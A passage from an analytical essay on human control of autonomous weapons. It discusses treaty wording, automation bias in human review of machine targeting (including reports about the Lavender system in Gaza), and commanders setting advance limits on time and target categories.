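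There are good arguments for this position. Using a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants in a crowded town is illegal whatever software it runs. Rules about what an attack may do tend to last longer than rules about technology. The 1977 Protocol applies to today's drones, although the governments that adopted it knew nothing of such weapons. A treaty that defined its subject badly might also ban the guns that protect ships.

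The weakness of existing law is that it states the goal and leaves most of the method to people on the spot. To apply it to a weapon that searches for targets by itself, someone has to decide how certain target identification must be, how long the weapon may search and which tests count as proof. If each government decides this in private, other countries cannot check its answers. Austria warned delegates about "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Varella reports that Pakistan considered it irrelevant whether a phrase such as "human control" already appears in the law, and wanted to know whether the safeguards would meet present dangers.

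A binding treaty that required only "context-appropriate" judgement would leave the same questions open. A ban on attacking people, or a limit on hours of use, would settle some of them, and inspectors or courts could more easily tell whether an army had complied.

### A person who approves each attack

The most demanding rule would require a person to judge every attack the machine proposes. At the checkpoint, a soldier would look at the camera image of the farmer and decide whether to fire. She could notice the sheepdog, but she might also trust the machine's label, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

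In a study published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick used a flight simulator to test how people use a computer's advice. Students had to respond to events shown on their gauges, which were always right. Some also had a computer, usually right, that announced events and recommended what to do. When it failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the gauges. When it recommended something that the gauges contradicted, the students followed it in about two-thirds of cases.

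If soldiers at the checkpoint behaved the same way, they would wrongly approve attacks on about 13 of the 20 civilians whom the machine flags in a week. Their review would spare about seven people, far fewer than one might expect from the rule. Soldiers might act differently from students, partly because they know that someone may die. But professional pilots have made similar mistakes in simulators, and the Patriot crews had learned in training to trust their computer.

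Armies can reduce automation bias. In a follow-up study, Skitka and her colleagues found that students made fewer of these errors when they expected to have to justify their accuracy. An operator could also record her own judgement before seeing the machine's output. The December draft recommends training, understandable displays and measures against automation bias, but sets no limit on how many attacks one person may approve in an hour.

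All of these measures can fail when people must review many targets quickly. In a 2024 +972 Magazine report, unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said that some of them had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a target in Gaza, mainly checking that the person was a man. The Israeli military disputed this and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, a human approved every attack but had no time to find out whether Lavender was wrong.

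### Judgement exercised in advance

Alternatively, people can make the judgement beforehand. A commander might permit a drone to attack up to three tanks within five kilometres of a bridge over the next hour. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the chair of the Geneva group asked whether people could exercise judgement and control in this "more indirect manner".

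Devitt develops the idea furthest with her "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients set out the treatment they want if they become unable to decide for themselves. Before sending out an autonomous system, people with command authority would decide what it may do. They would first work with the system in simulations, exercises and trials until they were confident that it could identify legitimate targets. Engineers would slow down a simulation of a very fast weapon so that people could follow each decision, and speed up a simulation of an undersea vehicle that does almost nothing for weeks. Commanders would then be answerable for what they had authorised.

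The proposal addresses a real problem. Asaro, whom Devitt quotes, argues that people who decide to kill must have enough time to deliberate. They may have that time the day before an attack but not while a missile is approaching. A written authorisation also makes it easier to find out afterwards who permitted what. Devitt does not specify which uses would be acceptable, and leaves open whether such systems behave predictably enough.

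The medical comparison also shows what can go wrong. In a randomised trial published in 2001, Peter Ditto and colleagues asked relatives or friends whom 401 older patients had chosen to decide for them to predict which treatments the patient would want in various illnesses. Neither reading the patient's advance directive nor discussing it with the patient made the predictions significantly more accurate. These relatives and friends knew the patient, but a weapon would have to apply a commander's directive without such knowledge. Patients also bear the risk of a badly written directive themselves, whereas a commander's mistake mostly harms other people.

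A commander's limits are part of the weapon's specification in the broad sense, like the rules and training examples its makers supplied. She writes them before the situation arises, so she can leave something out, as the designers at Thule left out the moon. Unlike a designer in a factory, she knows which war this is, who lives near the bridge and what her scouts saw this morning. Her specification may be much better than the makers', but it still cannot include a judgement about something she has not thought of.

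Limits can protect people even from surprises that nobody foresees, by leaving less time for them. Suppose that something the drone would misjudge, such as a column of refugees on farm tractors, comes past the bridge once every 200 hours on average. The chance that it happens during a mission of *t* hours is

1 − e<sup>−*t*/200</sup>

which is about 0.5% for one hour and 57% for a week. The cap of three attacks limits the harm if it does happen. Neither limit requires the commander to have thought of tractors, though she would need some idea of how often surprises occur to know whether an hour was short enough.

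How precisely she chooses the target also matters. On the last day of the Geneva talks, in den Bosch distinguished between a particular formation that officers have picked out and a category within which the weapon selects what to attack. Officers who send a weapon after a tank column they have watched have judged those tanks, but if they send it after "tanks", they have judged only a description. According to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), users of weapons that select targets within a category are unlikely to know who or what they will strike, or when or where.

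A description of the target is usually enough for a ship's gun, because little can happen in the next minute to make shooting down a missile wrong. On the road to the bridge, a tank crew may climb out and surrender, or a family may shelter beside a wreck. An officer watching by video could cancel the attack if she had time to look and did not rely only on the label on her screen. If she made no further judgement after signing the directive, the drone would still have her permission to fire in either case.
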